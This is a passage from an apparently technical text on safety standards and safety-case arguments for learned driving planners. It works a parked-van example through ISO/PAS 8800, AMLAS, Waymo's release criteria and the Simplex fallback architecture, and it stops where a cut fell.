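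The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas. It addresses known hazards by redesigning the planner or narrowing the ODD, then testing again. It looks for unknown hazards through analysis, varied simulations and long test drives, and each discovery moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2. No search can show that area 3 is empty, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much of the evidence comes from scenario tests, for which ISO 34502 provides a framework.

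The four areas are an imperfect fit for a learned planner because a scenario describes traffic, and a network may react to things that no description of traffic contains. Alpamayo-1.5, the model that Cercola and colleagues tested, planned its speed mostly from its own recent speed. Such a planner might pass a van safely after approaching at 8 m/s but dangerously after approaching at 12 m/s, so the developer could assign the van scenario to area 1 based on the slower approach. Retraining can also move a scenario from area 1 to area 2 even when nothing on the street has changed.

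ISO 21448 covers machine learning only in an annex. Simkin (2023) gives the annex's title as "Implications for Machine Learning" in *AI and Functional Safety*. A later document builds on the annex.

### ISO/PAS 8800: a life cycle for trained components

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI components and extends ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. It gives principles for building a safety argument for each project, because ISO decided that the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements. Two developers can therefore set very different thresholds and both conform. ISO also chose to concentrate on machine learning without going into the details of deep neural networks, which most learned planners use.

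*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, works through most of the life cycle for a camera-based stop-sign detector. The example does not include planning.

The life cycle begins with safety requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to other standards. In the example, that analysis limits the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins turns this limit into requirements for the detector, which must find stop signs on the planned path in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position. The machine-learning team needs a measurable target, so Hawkins requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in specified levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to the sign. Mean average precision is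 a combined score for missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes.

The example does not give the calculation that connects these numbers, which a sceptical reviewer would want to see. How safe a 95% detection rate is depends heavily on how the errors cluster. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will almost never miss a whole sign. But a detector could also find signs in about 95% of frames while missing every frame of one sign in twenty, and its vehicle could drive straight through the junction at a missed sign.

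The requirements then determine what data the developers need. Hawkins asks for images that are relevant to the vehicle, accurately labelled, balanced between sign types and complete in their coverage of conditions. The example starts with about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads, and the developers remove images of signs that British roads don't have. Completeness is the hardest to achieve, because the listed conditions allow 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each type of sign needs its own set, which is more than there are images. Some combinations cannot occur, and the developers fill other gaps with synthetic rain, fog and glare.

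During design, the developers start from a network used earlier in an automated truck, train many versions and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. They record the reasons for each choice. People outside the development team then collect a separate set of images for verification, including difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to the middle of the haze scale. The developers have to report the drop beyond that point as a known limitation to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who might restrict driving in thick fog.

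Each stage adds a piece to the assurance argument, the part of the safety case that concerns the AI component. The stages resemble those of AMLAS, a University of York method for arguing that machine-learning components are safe. After release, ISO expects the developer to collect field data, assess new risks, retrain and revalidate where necessary, and periodically re-examine the argument. Hawkins's example ends before this stage.

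### The whole vehicle: ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

A vehicle can be unsafe even if a component such as its stop-sign detector is safe. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the complete ADS at Levels 3 and 4. The developer defines what the system does and how much risk is acceptable, derives safety requirements, designs and verifies the system, validates it as a whole and monitors it in service. The document also describes how a safety case can connect these activities. One of its example methods validates the vehicle by computing collision rates.

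All of this applies to a planner with learned parts, but ISO/TS 5083 gives specific guidance on AI only in Annex B, about 17 of its 158 pages. The annex applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving and is "informative", so it adds no requirements. The document may change soon, since ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication.

UL 4600 prescribes what a safety case must address and leaves the design to the developer. In Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving division, said, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it." The standard's clauses state requirements, each followed by a list of prompts. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and extends the safety case to anything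 their safety depends on, including infrastructure and support services. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and expects developers to add their own prompts.

The useful prompts for a trained planner concern evidence. The extract on GlobalSpec requires the developer to consider incomplete or biased training data and inaccurate simulation models. Both concerns apply to a scorer trained on replayed drives in which no pedestrian stepped out from behind a van. The standard sets no minimum number of such pedestrians and no required accuracy for the simulator, so much depends on how rigorously the assessor questions the evidence.

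In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) regard ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and recommend using UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 together. The combination is sensible because ISO/TS 5083 gives the developer a process to follow and UL 4600 helps a reviewer look for omissions in the result.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

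AI is also used in the safety functions of factory machines and robots. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers all industries and distinguishes several ways AI can be involved with safety functions. AI can perform the safety function, as the taxi's safety network does when it discards dangerous manoeuvres. Conventional software can protect AI-controlled equipment, as the checker does. Engineers can also use AI to develop safety functions.

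TR 5469 also sorts AI technologies into classes. Class I technology can satisfy existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is enough for Class III. A small network with a few inputs might qualify for Class II if engineers can test it thoroughly, but this is much harder to argue for a large end-to-end planner. The classes help engineers describe disagreements about where a planner belongs, but do not settle them. ISO/PAS 8800 does not use these classes.

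TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will succeed it. BSI says the project is needed because general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI. The series is still in development. Voting on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026.

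### Which clause catches the overrated manoeuvre?

In the earlier example, the generator proposes one slow pass of the van and fifty fast ones. Errors in the value network give one of the fast passes the highest score, so the taxi takes it even though slowing is better.

Under ISO 26262, the software tests pass and the hardware monitors detect no fault. The standard helps only if the developer has given the checker its own requirement for speed beside vehicles that block the view. ISO 21448 works better, but only if someone has listed the hidden pedestrian as a scenario and tested the whole planner in it, because the result then counts as hazardous whichever network made the mistake.

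Tests under Clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800, which covers verification and validation, can miss the error or catch it, depending on their scope. A test of the value network alone on a fixed list of trajectories misses it. But developers must also test the integrated AI system, as Hawkins notes, and that test exposes the error if the developer's "AI system" includes both the value network and the generator, which supplies the fifty fast passes. Otherwise, the error stays hidden until somebody validates the whole vehicle.

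Engineers can also find the hazard through analysis, before there is a network to test. Clause 13 covers safety analysis, and ISO's 2024 draft included a worked example of systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). In STPA, engineers ask when each control action would be unsafe. For example, "keep 12 m/s" is unsafe beside a van that could hide a pedestrian, and the engineers can turn that finding into a requirement.

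An accurate value network with a bad reward is harder to detect. If the reward does not account for hidden pedestrians, the network can predict it perfectly and pass every accuracy test under ISO/PAS 8800, whether tested alone or within the planner. The developer has to notice that the reward does not express the safety requirement, which ISO 21448 would class as an insufficiency of specification. Validating collision rates under ISO/TS 5083 might also expose the problem, but only if the data include enough cases of hidden pedestrians stepping out.

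### Guidance written for tasks with correct answers

The published guidance favours perception. The section of ISO/PAS 8800 on deriving detailed requirements is about supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the desired output. The model assurance argument in ISO's draft is also for supervised learning. Hawkins works with stop signs, and Thomas and Conrad's paper on trains deals with obstacle detection.

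The table shows what happens when a developer tries to follow Hawkins's steps for a planner.

| Step | Stop-sign detector | Planner beside the van |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what is correct | The sign is there or it isn't | Several speeds are acceptable, and competent drivers disagree about the best |
| Set a performance requirement | Detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres | A limit on passes that leave too little room to stop, which depends on assumptions about pedestrians |
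| Balance the data | Equal numbers of each type of sign | No obvious types to count, and recorded drives mostly show ordinary driving |
| Test robustness | Add haze until the score falls | Vary the van, the taxi's recent speed and the number of candidate trajectories |
| Verify | Compare outputs with labels on new images | Let the planner drive in simulation, because each choice changes its next input |

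A planner that learns by imitation has a label for every scene, which is what the human driver did, so the guidance for supervised learning formally applies. But whether the planner matches that label does not determine whether it is safe.

A safety network doesn't have this problem, because it predicts collisions, which either happen or don't, and engineers can check its estimates against simulation results. Collisions are rare, so the check takes many simulation runs. Standards can also supply missing assumptions. IEEE 2846, for example, covers what a safety model should assume about other road users. Engineers have the least help with the policy and value networks, because these deal with what counts as good driving.

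ISO/PAS 8800 is not limited to perception, and STPA suits planners well because it starts from control actions. In June 2026, ISO began work on two reports, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and one that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. The second may add worked examples, and one for a planner would be more useful than another for a detector. In October 2026, ISO also registered the first parts of a full ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology and leave particular methods and applications to later parts.

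### Does AI need separate assurance?

The growing body of AI documents rests on the assumption that AI needs its own assurance process. Supporters of that view can point to the problems with tracing, code coverage and human review described earlier, which Thomas and Conrad also report for learned components on trains. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has argued that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", meaning the V-shaped development process in which every level of specification has a matching level of testing. That process normally gives engineers good reason to believe a system is safe before they test it, and the tests then confirm or refute that belief. Training a network on data removes much of the reason to believe it is safe before testing.

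*What's Really Different with AI* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that standards and researchers separate "AI-based" from "classic" systems too sharply. Many of the difficulties arise because developers cannot foresee every situation in the open world, whether they write the planner by hand or train it. Every automated vehicle therefore needs a careful definition of safe behaviour, recorded assumptions about its surroundings and monitoring in service. The boundary between the two kinds of system is also unclear. Nolte and colleagues find the definition of AI in the European Union's AI Act so broad that it could include complex systems of hand-written rules, and they prefer the one in ISO/PAS 8800, under which human knowledge does not completely define an AI model.

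They accept that dataset quality, the opacity of large models and sharp changes in output after small changes in input are problems specific to AI. But they object to treating all the uncertainty around an automated vehicle as if it came from these problems.

If a hand-written formula replaced the taxi's value network but had no term for hidden pedestrians, the taxi would still pass the van too fast, and better training data would not help. Both planners therefore need the same requirement for speed beside the van. But an engineer can read the formula and see the missing term. For the network, the developer needs evidence about training data, tests of the candidates the network selects, and paired tests that change only the van. Each side is therefore partly right. The requirements for behaviour should be the same for both planners, but the evidence that a planner meets them should depend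 on how it was made.

Nolte and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace AI requirements back to the safety of the whole vehicle but gives no specific method for doing so. A developer who follows the standard still has to work out how accurate a value network must be for the taxi to pass parked vans safely.

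## Building the argument from vehicle hazards to network-level claims

To find out how accurate the taxi's value network must be, the developer has to start with a claim about the whole vehicle that includes a threshold. The developer then looks for hazards that could make the claim false and turns each one into a requirement on a network, a monitor or some other part of the vehicle.

### Choosing the top claim and its threshold

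The usual top claim is that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. In ISO 26262, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable in the circumstances. Two companies can make this same claim and mean very different levels of safety. As Favaro and colleagues explain, the developer has to add acceptance criteria and validation targets, which are the values that the evidence must reach.

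One way to set the acceptable level of risk is positive risk balance, which requires the ADS to cause less harm than human drivers do in the same conditions. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) finds that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, and the EU's 2022 regulation both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Authorities often specify a "competent and careful" driver, who is safer than the average one.

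A taxi could outperform human drivers on average by preventing many rear-end collisions, even if it hit more pedestrians. Favaro and colleagues warn that aggregate figures can hide poor performance in specific scenarios, so Waymo combines these figures with criteria for individual events.

Another option, from British safety law, is to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The developer keeps adding safety measures until the burden of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, passing the van at 7 m/s instead of 8 would shorten the taxi's stopping distance from 9.3 to 7.6 metres and add about 0.9 seconds over 50 metres of road. If the taxi is already safer than human drivers at 8 m/s, positive risk balance gives the developer no reason to slow it further, but under ALARP the developer would have to justify keeping the higher speed.

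But ALARP alone could allow a dangerous taxi onto the road if no practicable measure would make it safe. It therefore works best below a fixed limit on risk, such as the human collision rate, and a developer can use both to define "unreasonable" risk.

### Finding the hazards

In hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers list the vehicle's functions and the ways each could go wrong, then combine these with driving situations. For example, "chooses a speed", "too high" and "passing a parked van" combine to give the hazard rated ASIL D earlier. The method is systematic, but engineers can only use it to find combinations of listed items.

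System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the losses engineers want to prevent, such as a pedestrian's death. The engineers draw the vehicle as a set of control loops, in which the planner issues commands and gets feedback through the sensors. For each command, they ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances, give it at the wrong time or apply it for the wrong duration. Then they work out how each unsafe case might arise. The table shows this analysis for the command "slow to 8 m/s".

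| Unsafe case | Possible cause | Requirement | Falls on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | Every candidate is a fast pass | The list includes a slow pass beside any vehicle that blocks the view | Policy network |
| Omitted | A fast pass gets the highest score | The slow pass wins in a stated share of scenes | Value network |
| Wrong circumstances: a car is close behind | Collision estimates cover only the road ahead | Estimates include following traffic | Safety network |
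| Too late | The sensors detect the van at 15 metres | Detection leaves the 20 metres needed to slow gently, at 2 m/s² | Vehicle |
| Too short | A faster candidate wins in a later cycle | The taxi holds its speed until it has passed the hidden area | Monitor |

The last column depends on what each part can do. A monitor can enforce a rule that engineers can state exactly, such as holding 8 m/s up to a certain point. A network will sometimes be wrong, so its requirement has to specify how often errors are allowed.

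### From a hazard to a number for one network

That frequency should follow from the top claim. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers hit a pedestrian once in ten million passes of a parked van, and the developer decides that the taxi must do so less than half as often, or less than once in 20 million passes. If a pedestrian steps out close in front of the taxi once in a million passes, the taxi may hit the pedestrian in at most 5% of these cases, compared with 10% for human drivers.

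Simulations show that the taxi hits the pedestrian in 4% of cases if it was passing slowly and 40% if it was passing fast. If *f* is the share of vans that the taxi passes fast, the criterion requires:

0.04(1 − *f*) + 0.40*f* ≤ 0.05

This gives *f* ≤ 1/36, so the planner may choose a fast pass beside at most one van in 36. The developer divides this allowance between two networks. The policy network may leave out the slow pass beside one van in 100, and the value network may rank a fast pass first beside one van in 60.

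The calculation assumes that the checker prevents no fast passes. If the checker turned nine in ten fast passes into slow ones, the networks could choose a fast pass beside 28% of vans and the taxi would still meet the criterion. This higher limit holds only if the checker works equally well on the vans that the networks get wrong.

The same figures affect the design of the safety network. Its limit in the first example, one estimated collision in 1,000 passes, is 20,000 times looser than the new criterion. But a useful limit per pass would require the network to distinguish a risk of 1 in 25 million from one of 1 in 2.5 million. Estimating the probability of a collision if somebody steps out would be more practical, because the network would only have to distinguish 4% from 40%.

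### The six stages of AMLAS for a value network

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, the York method, in six stages. In each stage, developers produce evidence and use it to fill in a GSN template. After a failure, they return to an earlier stage. The method is mainly for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to networks that learn by trial and error, and tries it on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. A value network helped to train the vehicle's policy network.

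In **stage 1, scoping**, the developers describe the component's role and surroundings and give it a safety requirement that doesn't mention machine learning. In the taxi example, the component ranks the trajectories on the list, and the requirement is that it rank a fast pass first for at most one van in 60.

Stage 2 translates this into measurable requirements. When the candidates include both slow and fast passes, a slow one must get the highest score in at least 59 of 60 van scenes. A robustness requirement extends this to different vans, approach speeds and numbers of candidates. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge for the AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis. Clinicians, safety engineers and developers had to define unsafe treatment together. A value network for driving presents a similar problem, because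 experts must first agree on which passes are unsafe.

Imrie and colleagues used the vehicle's requirements as the network's without translating them, because their network controlled the whole vehicle. The taxi's value network shares control with other components, so its developers can't do the same.

Stage 3, the data stage, produces separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification when the network is trained by supervised learning. Imrie and colleagues replace these with a training plan and two test plans, because a simulator generates the data as the network learns. The taxi's plans would specify how often simulated pedestrians step out, how fast they move and which vans hide them. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

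**Stage 4, learning,** produces the trained network, internal test results and a log of design decisions, including the reward. In 1,000 internal trials, the delivery vehicle reached its goal 60.2% of the time, just above the required 60%, and hit the obstacle 7.56% of the time, below the 10% limit. The success rate is weak evidence that the vehicle meets the 60% requirement, because chance alone could move it by about three percentage points in either direction.

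In Stage 5, verification, the separate team ran 500 random trials, and the vehicle again met its targets. In another 250 trials that started it close to the obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, over the limit of 20. Imrie and colleagues therefore advised returning to Stage 3. Even the earlier passes were doubtful, because the 20-step limit applied to every mission but the team compared it with an average. A similar test for the taxi would concentrate on vans with people behind them and use candidate lists from the real policy network.

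**Stage 6, deployment.** The developers test the network inside the complete system and log its errors. Paterson and colleagues point out that fitting a network onto a vehicle's computer can mean storing its weights less precisely. That could reverse the order of two close scores, so the taxi's developers would repeat the ranking tests on the vehicle's hardware.

### Published cases

Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, sees gaps in the safety-case literature as an obstacle to thorough assurance. The published safety cases for learned driving components are narrow.

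*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* presents RAISE, a method for vehicles that take instructions in ordinary language, and applies it to SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. The hazard analysis combines SimLingo's functions with nine operational scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. The analysis also includes "safe events", which describe the expected result when the vehicle obeys a harmless instruction.

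RAISE has one argument pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. If a passenger told the taxi to overtake the van immediately, the developer would need evidence that the taxi refuses when overtaking is dangerous and obeys when it is safe. The second pattern is useful because a vehicle that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

The SimLingo case applies only to the CARLA driving simulator. Its nine scenarios are all places or manoeuvres, and none specifies a hidden pedestrian. One stated reason for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points in the simulator, but avoiding them is little evidence of safety on a street.

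Sivakumar and co-workers wrote a safety case for a reinforcement-learning component in the QCar, a small research vehicle made by Quanser. It covers hazard analysis, requirements for the network and validation after deployment. According to Imrie and colleagues, the team applied only three of the AMLAS stages, and only after the component was finished. A safety argument made that late can reveal a bad reward only after the component has been trained on it.

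A third safety case covers the trajectory prediction component of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, and is part of a study of whether large language models can generate safety cases. Prediction is easier to assess than planning because each forecast can later be compared with where the road user went. But Apollo cannot predict the path of a pedestrian it hasn't detected, so the vehicle could still be a hazard even if every claim about its predictions were true.

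### How Aurora and Waymo organise their cases

Companies have to connect claims about components to everything else that affects safety. *Assurance Through Safety Cases* (Beuse and Lieu, 2023) describes how Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, does this by grouping claims under five principles: the vehicle must be proficient in normal driving, fail-safe when something breaks, continuously improving, resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and trustworthy, which includes the company's culture. A claim about the taxi's speed beside the van would come under "proficient".

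Aurora then selects the claims that apply to each use. With a human operator on board, the case includes claims about that person's training. Without an operator, Aurora replaces those claims with others, such as the vehicle's ability to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) after a fault. Each claim has one owner responsible for completing its evidence, which matters for the van because its evidence comes from several teams.

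Beuse and Lieu want every company to share its safety case but oppose a legal duty to produce one, because they fear that companies would treat it as a box-ticking exercise. That could happen, but a voluntary system lets the companies with the weakest arguments keep them private.

Waymo divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, and in-service operational hazards come from the surrounding service, such as badly secured cargo. One behavioural safeguard the company mentions in its 2023 account is limiting speed where something blocks the view, as the taxi needs to do beside the van.

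Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies this analysis before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle. The criteria are:

1. system safety analysis
2. cybersecurity
3. verification and validation of requirements
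4. collision avoidance tests
5. predicted collision risk
6. impeded progress
7. compliance with the rules of the road
8. interactions with vulnerable road users
9. high-severity scenarios
10. conservative severity estimates for reported bugs
11. risk management
12. field safety

Several of these criteria would apply to the parked van. In collision avoidance tests, Waymo compares its system with a reference model, such as a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict. For predicted collision risk, it compares collision rates per million miles with a human benchmark at each level of severity. The criterion for impeded progress covers excessive caution, such as a taxi stopping behind every parked van.

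The owner of each method reports its results to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to a safety board. The board approves the targets before the evaluation and later decides whether to release the software. It can limit the release to certain conditions, cap the fleet's mileage or introduce the software gradually. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

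Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not how strict its targets are. The criteria also apply to any ADS design. A developer could use them to judge whether the taxi hits too many pedestrians, but would still have to work out how much of that risk the value network may contribute.

### The argument for the parked van

In the earlier GSN fragment, claim G2 was that the probability of hitting a pedestrian when passing a van stays below the acceptance criterion. That criterion now has a numerical value, and the developer can divide G2 into claims about the networks and safeguards.

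**G2: Within its ODD, the taxi hits a hidden pedestrian less than once in 20 million passes of a parked van.**

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| G2.1 The policy network leaves out a slow pass beside at most one van in 100 | Candidate lists from simulated and recorded scenes, including unusual vans |
| G2.2 The value network ranks a fast pass first beside at most one van in 60 | Rankings of real candidate lists, with up to fifty fast passes on each |
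| G2.3 The safety network tells a 4% collision risk from a 40% risk if somebody steps out | Simulated crashes kept out of training, with results for the trajectories that pass the filter |
| G2.4 The checker rejects any trajectory that is too fast for the view past the van | Inspection of the rule, and tests with deliberately bad trajectories |
| G2.5 The fallback slows the taxi without causing another collision | Track tests and simulations with traffic close behind |
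| G2.6 A pedestrian steps out close to the taxi at most once in a million passes | Road observations, with an allowance for people the sensors missed |

G2.1, G2.2, G2.6 and the simulated collision rates of 4% and 40% support the number. The other claims provide a margin in case one of these is wrong. G2.6 is easy to forget because it concerns pedestrians and no engineer is responsible for it.

The developer should also record defeaters, and two are serious enough to change the result.

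**D1: The value network's errors cluster beside the most dangerous vans.** Suppose one van in 80 has its rear doors open, and the network ranks a fast pass first beside all of these vans and no others. The network still satisfies G2.2. People unload vans with open doors, so suppose half of the pedestrians who step out do so beside these vans. The taxi would then hit 22% of the pedestrians who step out, or about one pedestrian in every 4.5 million passes. That is more than four times the limit and over twice the human rate, even though the sub-claims about the networks' average error rates are true. The developer could answer D1 by setting a separate limit for each type of van, or by having the checker enforce a low speed beside vans with open doors.

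**D2: Slowing down encourages people to cross.** If pedestrians step out twice as often in front of a slow taxi, even a planner that always passes slowly would hit a pedestrian once in every 12.5 million passes. That rate is still better than human drivers' but fails the criterion. Simulation can settle this only if its pedestrians respond to the taxi's speed as real ones do. Observations from supervised driving would help, and if they confirmed D2, the developer would have to lower the taxi's passing speed or weaken the claim.

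### Confirmation bias and false precision

The argument covers open doors only because somebody thought of them. Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. Favaro and colleagues report a further criticism, that GSN makes this worse by arranging separate claims in a tidy tree. The table above has that weakness. An engineer assigned to G2.2 would look for evidence about the average van and might never ask where pedestrians step out, since that belongs to G2.6.

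Waymo writes its arguments in tables instead of diagrams to keep them usable inside the company, and accepts that the same criticism may apply to tables. To counter the bias, it added separate columns for limitations and counterarguments. The people who write the case are independent of those who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. These measures help, but everyone involved works for the company that wants to release the vehicle, so an external assessor would have less reason to accept a convenient answer.

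Defeaters can also become a formality if the people writing the case choose ones they can easily refute. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) provides templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, where reviewers can record their doubts. Having someone outside the project write the defeaters would be better still.

A numerical confidence in the whole argument is also hard to justify. Suppose a case has ten sub-claims, all of which must be true, and experts are 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the sub-claims all depend on the same simulator and would be false together, it is 95%. If no two can be false together, it is 50%. Developers rarely know which assumption is closest to the truth, and the 95% is usually a judgement that nobody has checked against the record of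 past safety cases.

Favarò and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think it is currently impossible to combine the risks from all sources of harm into a single figure, so Waymo's committee and board weigh the results qualitatively. This avoids false precision, but the decision then depends on expert judgement that outsiders cannot easily examine.

The developer can partly remedy this by attaching a safety performance indicator (SPI) to each claim that can be measured in service. For G2.2, the developer could count how often the value network ranks a fast pass first across the fleet, with a separate count for vans with open doors. If the count exceeded the limit, the claim would be false, even if the experts had been confident in it.

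## Switching to a verified fallback: the Simplex architecture

If engineers could prove the parked-van argument's claims about the checker and the fallback, the taxi would stop in time for obstacles ahead, no matter how badly its networks ranked the manoeuvres. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha turned this idea into the Simplex architecture, a design for control software. It is the classic form of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks an untrusted component during operation and overrides it before the system crosses a safety limit.

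### Two controllers and a switch

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wrote *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* for industrial computers, not cars. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and update control software while it was running.

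A Simplex system has an unverified controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. In the taxi, the unverified controller is the planner with its neural networks. The verified controller might only brake in a straight line. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

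The simple controller doesn't have to match the planner's abilities, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. It never has to merge or overtake, so it can be simple enough to verify. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation, whose committee Sha chaired, describes the result as a system that combines the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

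Sorting software provides a simple example of the principle. A fast, untrusted program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is correct. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead. A vehicle can't return to its earlier state in this way. By the time a check shows that the taxi is too close to a pedestrian, it may be too late to brake, so the decision module has to consider where the next command could lead.

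### The recoverable region

The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A taxi moving at 12 m/s with a wall 5 metres ahead has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time.

In every cycle, the decision module switches to the simple controller if any command the planner could issue could take the taxi out of the recoverable region by the end of the next cycle. The taxi starts inside the region. In each cycle, either every command the planner could issue would leave it inside, or the simple controller takes over and can keep it safe from there. The taxi therefore never leaves the region, regardless of how the planner chooses its commands.

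Elementary mechanics is enough to find the region for a taxi that only has to brake, but other systems need more advanced mathematics. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, find the region with a function whose value marks a boundary that the system cannot cross under the simple controller. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the vehicle instead computes, while driving, all the positions it could reach, and switches to the simple controller if any of them overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach.

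### The parked van on dry and wet roads

Suppose the taxi is travelling at speed *v*, a cycle lasts *T* seconds and the planner can accelerate at no more than *a*. After the switch, the brakes take *τ* seconds to respond, during which the speed stays constant, and then slow the taxi at rate *b*. The clear road needed before the module can allow another cycle is:

*d* = (*vT* + ½*aT*²) + (*v* + *aT*)*τ* + (*v* + *aT*)² / 2*b*

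The first term is the distance the taxi covers in the cycle if the planner accelerates as hard as it can. The other two are the distance covered during the brake delay and the braking distance, both calculated from the higher speed at the end of the cycle. With *v* = 12 m/s, *T* = 0.1 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *τ* = 0.2 s and *b* = 6 m/s², that speed is 12.2 m/s, and the sum is 1.21 + 2.44 + 12.40 = 16.05 metres. The module lets the planner continue while at least that much clear road remains, and otherwise brakes.

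If the planner was in fact holding 12 m/s, the check first fails when 14.85 to 16.05 metres remain. Stopping from 12 m/s takes 14.4 metres, so the taxi stops with roughly 0.5 to 1.7 metres to spare.

The table repeats the calculation for a lower speed and for a wet road on which the brakes manage only 3 m/s².

| Speed and road | One more cycle (m) | Brake delay (m) | Braking (m) | Clear road needed (m) |
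|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s, dry | 1.21 | 2.44 | 12.40 | 16.05 |
| 8 m/s, dry | 0.81 | 1.64 | 5.60 | 8.05 |
| 12 m/s, wet | 1.21 | 2.44 | 24.81 | 28.46 |
| 8 m/s, wet | 0.81 | 1.64 | 11.21 | 13.66 |

A module that used the dry-road figure in the rain would brake about 12 metres too late, and the taxi would reach the obstacle at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply to a road with better grip. Always assuming a wet road would avoid this but would cause many unnecessary interventions in dry weather. Czarnecki describes a compromise in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, in which a monitor restricts the ODD during the drive as conditions or the vehicle's health get worse. Worn brakes cause the same problem as rain. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves so much that the original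 Simplex design no longer works.

The calculation also depends on how much of the road the module treats as clear. Measuring only to detected objects doesn't protect the hidden pedestrian, as the ASIL decomposition example showed. Until the sensors can see behind the van, the module has to treat the road as clear only up to the point where a hidden person could appear.

Suppose the sensors can see behind the van from 10 metres away. At 8 m/s on a dry road, the taxi needs 8.05 metres to stop, so the module lets it continue. At 12 m/s, the module brakes about 16 metres before the hidden spot. The switch therefore enforces a slow pass even if the value network scores a fast one higher. On the wet road, the taxi would have to slow to about 6.7 m/s to avoid an intervention. The calculation also needs an assumption about how far a person might move after the sensors have seen behind the van, which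 formal safe-distance rules are meant to supply.

### Reducing needless stops

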